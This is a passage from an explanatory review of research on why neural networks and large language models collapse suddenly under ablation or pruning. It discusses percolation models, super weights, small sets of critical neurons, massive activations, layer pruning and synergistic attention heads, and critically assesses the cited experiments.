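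The formula also shows that the input was still connected to the output when the networks tested by Pan and colleagues collapsed. Their networks had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. Even at 83 per cent removal, the chance of having cut every path was below one in 2,000 for every size they tested.

Pesce and colleagues suspect the same of their own networks. They infer that some pathways from input to output remained after accuracy had reached its minimum, because the networks' outputs were still more confident than a uniform guess over the ten classes. This inference is weak because a fully disconnected network gives the same output for every image, and that output can still confidently favour one class.

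### Neurons that need many inputs at once

Experiments on living neurons suggest how a network can fail while it is still connected. Breskin, Soriano and colleagues (2006), in *Percolation in living neural networks*, grew cultures of about 250,000 rat neurons and weakened the connections with a drug that blocks receptors at excitatory synapses. At each dose, they applied electric pulses of rising voltage and recorded what share of a sample of neurons fired. If that share jumped at some voltage, a large group was firing together, and they took the size of the jump as the size of the giant component.

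The giant component shrank as the connections weakened. It vanished at 36 per cent of full strength in ordinary cultures, and at 24 per cent in cultures where a second drug had silenced the inhibitory connections. Connectivity recovered when the researchers washed the drug out. The experiment took about four hours, so the curve mostly reflects reserves the cultures already had rather than anything like retraining.

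Close to the threshold, the size of the giant component followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. A random graph has an exponent of 1, so the giant component in the cultures stayed larger and then shrank more steeply. Eckmann, Feinerman and colleagues (2007) caution in *The Physics of Living Neural Networks* that the fitted exponent may differ from the true critical exponent, because the fit includes data from far above the threshold.

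A neuron needs several active inputs at once to fire, though Breskin and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one is enough. Cohen, Keselman and colleagues (2010) built this requirement into the theory in *Quorum Percolation in Living Neural Networks*, and estimated that a neuron in an untreated culture needs about 15 active inputs, out of an average of 50 to 150. The drug weakens each input, so the neuron needs more of them. When inputs are at 24 per cent of full strength, it needs about 62, more than many neurons have. The wiring is still in place at that point, but too few neurons can collect enough input to keep the activity going.

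This model gives the distributed view a more plausible mechanism than loss of connection. Each neuron starts with more inputs than it needs, and the network responds as a whole until that surplus runs out. In the cultures, the giant component stayed near full size at first and then shrank to nothing. Cohen, Keselman and colleagues could reproduce that initial plateau in simulations only by giving every neuron a minimum number of incoming and outgoing connections, so that each started with a surplus.

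### What would count as a link in a transformer

The residual stream makes loss of connection an even less likely explanation in language models. Even if a researcher deleted every attention and feed-forward block, the starting vector would still reach the output unchanged, and the prediction at each position would still depend on the token there. The situation Devlin and Sanders describe, in which no path survives, therefore never arises.

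Attention heads provide a connection that the residual stream does not, because only they move information between token positions. But a single surviving head can still link one position to another, so if a model collapses while many heads remain, loss of connection alone cannot explain the collapse.

A percolation model of a transformer would need a stricter definition of a link than whether one part can reach another through the residual stream, since that would connect almost every part to every other and predict no collapse. A more useful definition would link an earlier part to a later one if removing the earlier part substantially changes the later one's output. Researchers can measure these links, but they are more complicated than those in a standard percolation model. They differ in strength, one part can suppress another as well as support it, and both strength and sign can change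 with the input.

The model would also need a rule for when a part still works. The cultured neurons suggest a quorum, in which a part fails once its combined useful input falls below some level. A convincing test would be to predict the cliff's position from couplings measured in the intact network before running the ablation. Pesce and colleagues and Pan and colleagues studied small classifiers in which a link is a weight, so their results offer little guidance on choosing links in a transformer.

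### Redundancy that pruning does not reach

A cliff can also appear while much of a network's redundancy is still intact. Pruning removes weights or neurons, but the redundancy may lie in combinations of many weights. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redundancy in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. They trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons on data generated by a random "teacher" network with 10. A student with more than 10 hidden neurons has more than the task requires.

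Their measure starts from how sensitive a trained student's outputs are to its weights. If someone changes the weights by a small vector *δ*, the outputs change by an amount (half the mean squared difference) of about

½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where the matrix *H* records the sensitivities. The eigenvectors of *H* are directions in the space of all weights, and each direction can involve every weight in the network. The corresponding eigenvalues rank the directions by how strongly they affect the outputs. Matveev and colleagues rebuilt each student from its top *k* directions alone and found the smallest *k* that brought the error below a set tolerance. They call this number the behavioural recovery rank.

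Up to the teacher's width, each extra neuron raised the rank by 10.8 directions. Beyond it, each extra neuron added 21 parameters but raised the rank by only 1.7 directions, so the extra capacity was almost entirely redundant. Three standard pruning methods, applied to the same students without retraining, failed to remove most of this redundancy. The number of parameters they had to keep continued to rise as the students grew wider.

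Part of this gap arose because the remaining weights were not adjusted. When the researchers recalculated the best output weights after each removal, the method that removes whole neurons no longer kept more parameters in wider students, though the two methods that remove single weights still did. This may also help explain why retraining allowed Pesce and colleagues to prune so far, since retraining lets a network use redundancy that simple deletion cannot.

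The result may not carry over to larger networks. On MNIST, the rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, with no sign of levelling off, and Matveev and colleagues trained only one network of each width. Even in the teacher-student setting, the levelling off disappeared when they required a very close match. But for the wide students at moderate tolerances, the result implies that pruning can push a network past its cliff even though a smaller number of well-chosen directions would still reproduce its behaviour.

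## The case for a few critical parts

A few critical parts could cause a cliff even if the network's redundancy has not run out. Most parts may matter little, while everything the network does passes through a few that nothing else can replace. Performance would then collapse when one of those few is removed.

If a network depends on a few critical parts, the position of the cliff should depend far more on the order of removal than on the amount removed, and removing those parts first should make performance collapse almost at once. The critical parts should also be the same for every input, because all of the network's work passes through them. Experiments on language models support both predictions, but one experiment also shows redundancy within this bottleneck.

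### One weight among seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found the most extreme case in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. When they set a single weight, which they call a super weight, to zero, the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one point and raised perplexity only to 6.1.

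The damage starts in a feed-forward block. The block expands the vector it reads into a much wider layer of hidden units, and a matrix called the down projection then turns their activity back into a vector as wide as the residual stream. Entry *j* of that output is

*y*ⱼ = Σₖ *W*ⱼₖ*x*ₖ

where *x*ₖ is the activity of hidden unit *k* and *W*ⱼₖ is the weight from that unit to the entry. If one unit is unusually active and its weight is unusually large, their product swamps the rest of the sum. In Llama-7B, this puts a huge value into one entry of the stream in an early layer. The value then persists through the later layers at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrank it by 75 per cent.

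To check whether the super weight acts only through this activation, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation. Average accuracy rose to 50 per cent, recovering about 42 per cent of the loss, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 721. The true recovery in accuracy may be lower, because on two of the seven tests the score with the activation restored matches the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31 per cent.

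Super weights are easy to find. Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through a model, looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down projections, removed the weight responsible, and repeated until the large activations were gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six. The instruction-tuned versions they checked had super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

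### Large weights are not always critical

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. In five of them they zeroed super weights at published coordinates, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to 47,951, and zeroing one made Mistral-7B's perplexity infinite. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell much less in one of the five, however. In the other five models they zeroed the two largest weights instead, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably.

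They conclude that the effect does not occur in all language models, but the experiment cannot establish this because they changed both the models and the method of choosing weights. Yu and colleagues had already found that size does not reliably identify critical weights, since some of the 7,000 weights they removed harmlessly from Llama-7B were larger than the super weight. A different search, described below, found small critical sets in the same or closely related versions of three of the five unaffected models. The null result is therefore evidence against choosing weights by size, but little evidence about whether those models have critical weights.

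Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, got better results by combining size with sensitivity. They score a weight *θ* by

−*θ* × ∂ℓ/∂*θ*

where ℓ is the loss and ∂ℓ/∂*θ* is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. The score is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight became zero. Masking about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought Llama-3.2-3B close to zero on most of four tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. The same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did much less damage.

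Masking the weights with the highest scores broke the model, and so did masking those with the lowest. According to the linear estimate, removing the lowest-scoring weights should reduce the loss. The score therefore identifies influential weights but doesn't predict the effect of removing them.

### Collapse from three to 45 neurons

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They first add random noise to the model's input 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average. They then zero the neurons one by one from the top of the list, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity has risen tenfold. The whole search uses a single passage of 30 tokens.

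Qin and colleagues found that zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to collapse a model, which they counted as a tenfold rise in perplexity. Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 in Qwen2.5-72B, and from 10 to more than 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 neurons to go from 7 to 101, barely past the threshold. When they required a hundredfold rise instead, zeroing 1,000 neurons did not collapse Qwen2.5-32B, so that model is much weaker evidence for a bottleneck than the other two.

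Qin and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-72B has over 1.1 billion neurons, but its feed-forward blocks contain only about 2.4 million hidden units. They define a neuron more broadly, as any activation that a layer and an index can identify, and they include the outputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices. Those outputs still total only about 7 million. Counting each output once for every token in a passage of about 160 tokens would give the published total, but they do not say how they calculated it.

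The definition of a neuron also affects how much ablating "three neurons" removes. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down projections, each of which supplies one entry of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. Zeroing such an output has the same effect as zeroing a whole row of the matrix, which in Llama-3.2-1B means 8,192 weights, including any super weight in that row.

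Qin and colleagues also compared removal orders in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Removing up to 1,000 neurons at random raised perplexity gradually. Removing neurons in order of activation size did more damage, and removing them in order of gradient did some damage that then levelled off, but neither caused a collapse. With Qin and colleagues' own ranking, the same models collapsed after the removal of three to seven neurons. Removing 1,000 of 7 million neurons at random has roughly a one in 7,000 chance of including any particular neuron, so a gradual rise in perplexity under random removal is no evidence against a bottleneck.

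The critical neurons barely depended on the input. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the search found the same three neurons with each of 16 passages in five languages. Ablating seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also collapsed two earlier Llama models of the same size. Similarly, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks in some models, play a pivotal role in many open models.

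The evidence that only down projections contain such neurons is less clear. Qin and colleagues describe the damage from masking other feed-forward matrices as mild. But zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked outputs of two of these, the up and gate projections, raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 13 to 498, well past their threshold for collapse. The model collapses after fewer outputs are zeroed in the down projections.

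### Four neurons that can stand in for one another

A list of neurons whose joint removal causes collapse may include some that don't contribute to it. Qin and colleagues checked this in two small models by masking every combination of the four critical neurons they had found in each. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons masked.

| Neurons masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
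|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 18.1–18.5 | 19.0–19.7 | 22.7–24.9 | 1,585,571 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 13.4–13.7 | 13.9–14.2 | 15.4–30.2 | 386,563 |

The jump also appears in the average loss, so it is not just a result of perplexity being the exponential of that loss. In the 1B model, masking any one of the four neurons adds at most 0.03 nats to the loss, masking any three adds at most 0.33, and masking all four adds 11.4, which is more than 120 times the sum of the four separate effects.

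The table shows something close to OR wiring, because any one of the four neurons keeps perplexity at 25 or below in the 1B model while the other three are off. Qin and colleagues instead call this a "cooperative dependency" and describe the neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each relies on the others. That would be AND wiring, as in the six-unit example. Masking one neuron would then disable all four, and perplexity would already be enormous in the second column.

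The four neurons are therefore backups for one another. "Cooperative" fairly describes the failure, which requires the loss of all four, but the function requires only one. Qin and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that removing a single neuron has little effect because the others compensate.

In network failure terms, the four neurons are a minimal cut, meaning that removing all of them stops the function but removing only some of them does not. Like a minimal cut of size one, which is a pure bottleneck, this set is a point of weakness, since removing four neurons out of millions destroys the model. But it also contains redundancy, because the four back each other up. Both explanations are therefore partly right for these two models, because the function depends on very few parts and the cliff comes only when the last of them is removed.

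Some backups work better than others. In the 3B model, perplexity stays at 15.4 with one of the four neurons on its own, but rises to 30.2 with another. The table doesn't show how the neurons compensate for one another. They might supply the same signal, or different signals that are each enough for some later step.

Cuts made of super weights differ in size. A single weight is a minimal cut in Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues list four super weights in OLMo-7B, in four different layers, all feeding the same entry of the residual stream. Subramanian and colleagues raised perplexity from 10 to 42,024 by zeroing only two of them, so the full set of four is larger than a minimal cut.

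A confirmed minimal cut may not be the smallest one in the network. The subset table rules out smaller cuts only among those four neurons, and the search follows one ranked list without testing other combinations. For the other models, a list of three or 45 neurons gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest cut, but it doesn't show how many of the listed neurons matter or whether they can compensate for one another.

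### Five neurons in one model, 1,200 in another

This limitation affects the two image-and-text models described earlier, one of which collapsed at step 5 and the other at step 1,200. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports results for images of ten kinds of object. LLaVA collapsed after losing five outputs of the gate projection or four of the down projection, for every kind of object. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing between 1,200 (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains) outputs of the gate projection, or between 1,000 and 14,400 of the down projection. Removing the same numbers of other neurons, chosen at random, had a negligible effect on either model.

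The critical neurons were in the part of each model that handles language. Masking 17 to 30 per cent of the neurons in LLaVA's image-processing part stopped its descriptions from matching the pictures but left them fairly fluent.

The researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activations and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. They interpret InstructBLIP's larger numbers as a sign that it is more robust, but a poorer ranking of its neurons could produce the same difference.

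InstructBLIP's language model is also a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which Yu and colleagues broke by zeroing a single weight. If that super weight survived fine-tuning, as super weights did in the tuned models they checked, zeroing the one output it feeds should collapse InstructBLIP too. The figure of 1,200 would then reflect how many unimportant neurons were ranked above a critical one. The paper reporting that figure acknowledges that its critical sets may not be minimal. Zeroing that one output would test whether InstructBLIP is more robust.

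The ranking that worked also differed between the two searches. Ranking by activation size alone identified LLaVA's critical neurons immediately, but when Qin and colleagues used that ranking on their large models, they found no collapse after ablating up to 1,000 neurons. A flat curve under one ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model has no small set of critical neurons.

### Doing the work or keeping it in range

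A computer stops when its power supply fails, although the power supply does no computing. The critical parts of a language model may have a similar role. They might carry the information the model works with, or only keep its activations within a range that the other parts can handle.

Several findings favour the second possibility, at least for super weights. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the huge activations that super weights produce, some of them 100,000 times larger than other activations. These activations stay nearly constant whatever the input, so they can carry almost no information about it. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as bias terms, fixed amounts that the model adds regardless of the text.

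*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific job for huge entries in the residual stream, which is to shrink the other entries. Before a block reads the residual stream, most current models divide the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. One huge entry makes this divisor much larger. For example, if a vector has one entry of size 1,000 and 4,095 of size 1, its root mean square is about 15.7, so the ordinary entries shrink to about 0.06. Removing the huge entry lowers the divisor to about 1, and every other entry reaches the next block about 16 times larger than before.

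The huge entry contributes little itself and mainly affects the size of the other entries. After the division, the model multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.006 for the outlier entries, compared with an average of about 1. In the example, a weight of 0.006 reduces the huge entry to about 0.4.

An experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this account well, though they ran it for another purpose. In two 70-billion-parameter models, they multiplied the critical neurons' activations by different factors and measured perplexity.

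| Factor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 26 | 189 | 1,296 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.0 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 11,940 | 21,948 | 126 | 401 | 12.5 |

Reversing the sign of every critical activation did far less harm than zeroing them. If the activations mattered because of the information they carried, reversing them should do at least as much harm as zeroing them. Rescaling could explain the difference, because a root mean square depends only on squared values, so it changes when activations are zeroed but not when their signs are reversed. But rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, since reversing the signs still raised perplexity about fivefold in the Llama model and sixteenfold in the other model.

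The table also shows that gradually weakening the same few neurons produced a cliff. Halving their activations hardly affected either model, but reducing them to 30 per cent caused a collapse, although no further neurons were lost.

Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the neurons matter only for their scale. They repeated the masking at three levels of numerical precision with almost identical results, which rules out rounding errors but not a role in rescaling. They also report that masking left the normalisation values exactly unchanged in every layer, which is hard to reconcile with outputs that changed completely. They would get this result if they had compared the normalisation's learned weights, which masking doesn't change.

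In a third test they removed the normalisation from one layer at a time, and the masked model still performed terribly. But all the other layers kept their normalisation, so this is weak evidence too.

The repair experiment by Yu and colleagues is a better objection. If a super weight mattered only because it produces one huge activation, restoring that activation should have repaired the model, but it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The super weight may carry some information, or the repair may have been incomplete because it restored the scale at only one position. The super weight feeds the same entry of the stream at every other token too, and Qiu and colleagues found entries that stay unusually large across most tokens and take part in rescaling.

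Subramanian and colleagues describe super weights as "fixed high-gain amplifiers" to which the rest of the network has adapted. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64 per cent. This suggests that the largest weights cannot change on their own without disrupting the others, although the random comparison comes from a single training run.

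If the critical parts mainly set a scale, a collapse after their removal reveals little about where in the model its computations happen. Qin and colleagues masked the critical neurons in three large models, and all three scored zero on seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. They infer that these neurons control fundamental language processing. But losing a common scale would also ruin all seven abilities, even if each relied on its own set of redundant parts spread widely through the model.

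Language models also do not have to depend on huge activations. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models and capped the values in the residual stream. Training failed with a cap of 100. When they added a gate to the attention blocks, a learned multiplier that can do the rescaling directly, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, though with slightly higher loss. Two released models, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, have similar substitutes built in and show no massive activations, though both still have some entries that are consistently larger than the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training.

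These models would allow a direct test of whether critical neurons matter because they set the scale. If so, the search by Qin and colleagues should need many more neurons to collapse a model that has another way to set it. The five model families they describe all predate these designs.

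## The case for parts that depend on one another

A network can also fail because its parts depend on one another. Suppose a model answers a question in ten steps, each using the result of the one before. All the steps are equally important, and none can replace another. If any step is removed, the later ones become useless even though they are intact. Similarly, in a pair of interdependent networks, a power station stops when its control server fails. On this view, a cliff occurs at the point where ablation breaks the chain of steps.

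If a function needs every part in a chain, removing any one of them ends the function, as in the six-unit example with AND wiring. The best candidate explanation for the flat stretch before a cliff is therefore that the researcher began by removing parts outside the chain. Removing whole layers is a good way to test this, because layers run in a fixed sequence and researchers can watch an answer form from one layer to the next.

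### Watching an answer form

In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and Qwen3-4B, which has 36. They used multiple-choice tests, mainly school science questions (ARC) and questions about which continuation of a scene is most plausible (HellaSwag).

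To find out what a model would answer if it stopped at layer *l*, they passed the residual stream at that layer through the model's final normalisation and output matrix. This gives each answer option a raw score *z*. The decision margin is the correct option's average lead over its strongest rival across *N* questions:

DM(*l*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*z* of the correct option − highest *z* among the wrong options)

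In the intact models, the margin stays negative for many layers and then jumps above zero, at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. But for Llama2-7B on HellaSwag, the margin never turns positive, and accuracy is very low even before pruning.

The layers before the jump still have an effect. Up to about layer 13 of Llama3-8B, one option dominates the predictions whatever the question. The predictions then spread over all the options between layers 13 and 18, and the correct option becomes the leading prediction only after that. This looks like a sequence of required steps, because the bias towards one option has to fade before the model can favour the correct one.

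### Pruning back to the transition

Shi and colleagues then removed layers one at a time without retraining. At each step they removed the layer that changed the direction of the residual stream least, then re-ranked the rest. If a removal caused a sharp drop in accuracy, they went back to the intact model and removed the same number of layers at once. Layers 18 to 20 of Llama3-8B, for example, were missing after seven removals, present again after eight and missing again after eleven. Because this procedure is meant to keep accuracy flat for as long as possible, it shows how late the cliff can come rather than where it would occur with a typical removal order.

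After eleven removals, Llama3-8B had lost layers 18 to 28, all from the transition onwards. The twelfth removal was layer 17, and by then the model had collapsed. In collapsed models, the margin stayed negative through the last layer. This is nearly the same as saying that they lost accuracy, since a model answers correctly when the right option leads at the last layer.

Models tolerated more pruning when the transition came earlier in the intact model. Across pairs of models and tasks, the transition layer and the share of layers removed before collapse had a correlation of −0.96. About 40 per cent of the layers in the two Llama models come after the transition, against 17 per cent in Qwen3-4B, which collapsed after much less pruning. But with only three models, two of which have almost the same transition layer, the correlation probably reflects little more than the difference between Qwen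 and the Llamas.

If ablation breaks a chain of dependent parts, much of the network's other work should remain intact, and Shi and colleagues found signs of this. They removed half the layers, which destroyed performance, and compared the remaining layers with those of the intact model using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Averaged over all tokens, the last layer of the pruned Llama3-8B most resembled layer 24 of the original, but at the token where the model gives its answer, it most resembled layer 9. They conclude that the model kept its knowledge but could no longer complete a decision. However, they had chosen to remove the layers that changed the residual stream least, so some of the similarity comes from that choice.

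Fine-tuning (further training) partly restored the jump in a Llama3-8B model that had lost 37.5 per cent of its layers. It also improved the margin in models that had lost 40.6 or 43.8 per cent, but the margin stayed below zero. Shi and colleagues infer that the heavily pruned models no longer have enough depth to reach a decision.

Results from a more heavily trained model suggest that depth is a less strict limit. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the layers of the model it came from, and its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, fine-tuned it further and found that it solved 23.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. That is a poor score, but these problems take several steps, and the model solved some of them with half the original depth.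 The failed repairs used three passes through the data, and their failure may therefore be due as much to the amount of training as to the number of layers.

### Early layers that the models could spare

According to Shi and colleagues, removing layers from before the transition causes immediate collapse. Their own results are less clear-cut. The fourth layer they removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, long before its transition at layer 30, and the model did not collapse. They also removed single layers and pairs from around the transition in Llama3-8B and averaged its accuracy over seven tests:

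| Layers removed | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 16 and 17 | 17 and 18 | 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 74.8 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 66.6 |

Layer 16 comes before the transition, yet removing it did slightly less harm than removing layer 18. Layer 17 stands out from its neighbours, so it looks more like a critical part than one of many equally important links.

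The results for pairs are even harder to reconcile with strict interdependence, because removing both layers of a pair did more damage than removing either one alone. If two layers were useless without each other, removing both would do about as much damage as removing one. Removing each pair also did more damage than its two single removals added together, provided the intact model's average accuracy was below 80.6 per cent. It almost certainly was, because removing layer 19 left accuracy at 75.9 per cent, and Shi and colleagues describe that loss as negligible. Damage greater than the sum points towards OR wiring, in which neighbouring layers partly cover for each other.

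The large losses were also confined to four of the seven tests. Without layers 17 and 18, accuracy on HellaSwag was 37.6 per cent, compared with 71.9 without layer 19 alone. Accuracy also fell steeply on the two ARC tests and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These four tests mostly offer four options per question. On the other three, which offer two, the scores differed by three points or less. Layers 17 and 18 may therefore help the model choose among several options rather than make decisions in general.

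### A poor fit between the remaining layers

Removing a block of layers removes their computation, but it also connects two layers that were never adjacent in training. The later layer then receives vectors unlike any it received in training. If this mismatch causes much of the collapse in performance, a simple correction between the two layers should restore much of what was lost.

Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, tried such a correction on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing seven consecutive layers out of 32 raised its average perplexity on three collections of text from 8.5 to 2,398. Accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 67.8 to 42.6 per cent, not far above the 36 per cent that guessing would give. They then inserted a single matrix *W* at the join, chosen to minimise

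‖*AW* − *B*‖²

where the rows of *A* are the vectors that entered the removed block in the intact model and the rows of *B* are the vectors that left it. They fitted *W* on 32 passages of text and changed nothing else. Perplexity fell to 27.8 and accuracy rose to 60.0 per cent, recovering 69 per cent of the loss.

A single matrix cannot carry out a series of nonlinear steps. It also acts on each token position separately, so it cannot move information between positions as attention heads do. Since the matrix still recovered most of the lost accuracy, most of that loss did not depend on steps that only the missing layers could perform. After eleven layers were removed, the same repair recovered only 40 per cent of the loss, so the case that the network needs such steps is stronger when more layers are removed.

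Part of the mismatch is in the size of the values, as *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) also proposed. In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every layer in two Llama models enlarges the values in the residual stream, in one early layer by more than 70 per cent. If a layer is missing, later layers add outputs of the usual size to a stream whose values are too small, so those outputs count for too much. Removing seven layers from LLaMA-3-8B raised its average perplexity from 8.5 to 58.4. Rescaling the stream by one number per removed layer reduced this to 37.4, re-ranking the layers after each removal without rescaling reduced it to 38.4, and doing both reduced it to 27.2.

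The number of remaining layers does not determine whether a model collapses, either. Yun and colleagues compared two rules for choosing seven layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. Without repair, one rule left accuracy at 57.1 per cent and the other at 42.6. Both pruned models had 25 layers, so depth cannot explain the 14.5-point gap.

### Arithmetic, code and ordinary text

Multiple-choice questions are a limited test of the sequence view, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because the model only has to pick an option. Tasks that require several steps should depend more heavily on a chain of layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made almost no difference, but removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding, while performance in summarizing news articles stayed mostly the same.

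Longer answers give a model more chances to go wrong, so the drops might have come from rambling or repetition rather than from a lost ability to calculate. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused many errors. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced brackets in the code it wrote.

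These results show that particular layers contribute something that arithmetic or correct code requires. Performance collapsed only when researchers ablated certain layers, and the position of those layers varied with the model and the task. This pattern fits a few critical layers better than a chain in which every step is necessary, because ablating any layer in such a chain should cause a collapse.

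Retraining also helps some abilities more than others. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned the pruned model on answers written by the intact one. The pruned model regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks that required writing an answer. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of a pruned Llama on the GSM8K training problems. Its score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the intact model. The remaining layers could relearn much of the lost ability but not all of it, at least with that amount of training.

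Ordinary text prediction recovers best from pruning. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that, without retraining, pruned models fell to chance at about the same point on next-token prediction as on question answering. After some retraining, next-token loss rose slowly and linearly with the number of layers removed, even where question-answering accuracy dropped sharply. So if removing layers breaks a chain of required steps, only particular tasks depend on that chain.

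### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Layers have an obvious order, but the attention heads within and across them could depend on one another in many ways. Information theory can help look for this dependence without removing anything, by measuring how much two sources reveal about a target, separately and together.

A target *Y* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability carries one bit of information. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

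| Relation between the sources and *Y* | From source 1 alone | From source 2 alone | From both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of *Y* | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Source 1 is a copy, source 2 is an unrelated coin flip | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to source 1 |
| *Y* is the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

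Losing one of the two copies loses no information, but losing either input to the exclusive-or loses all the information about its output, because the remaining input is uninformative by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) therefore associates redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility.

Most real pairs carry a mixture, so the total divides into four amounts:

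information from both = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Each source's separate information is the redundant amount plus its own unique amount. There are three measurable quantities and four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule to define redundancy. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' separate information.

Under this rule, a high synergy score does not prove that two parts depend on each other. Suppose *Y* consists of two independent bits and each source holds a different one. The sources neither duplicate nor depend on each other, and removing one loses exactly half the information. But each source alone provides one bit, so the rule counts one bit as redundant. That leaves no unique information, so the second bit must count as synergistic.

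### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They followed a method from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a study of interactions between brain regions. They had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families write 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to short stories. At every token, they recorded the size of each head's output vector.

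For each pair of heads, they measured how well the two sizes at one token predicted the two sizes at the next, and how much of that predictive information was synergistic or redundant. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, then ranked the heads separately on each measure. A head's final score is the difference between its two ranks. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they scored experts instead of heads.

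High scores clustered in the middle layers of every model, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. In Pythia-1B, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training, the core was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

They then switched off heads or experts in four models, from the highest score down, and compared the damage with that from five random orders. They measured damage with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities depart from the intact model's. In all four models, removal in synergy order changed the output more than random removal. In another test, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This reduced accuracy on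 MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than adding noise to random heads did. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.

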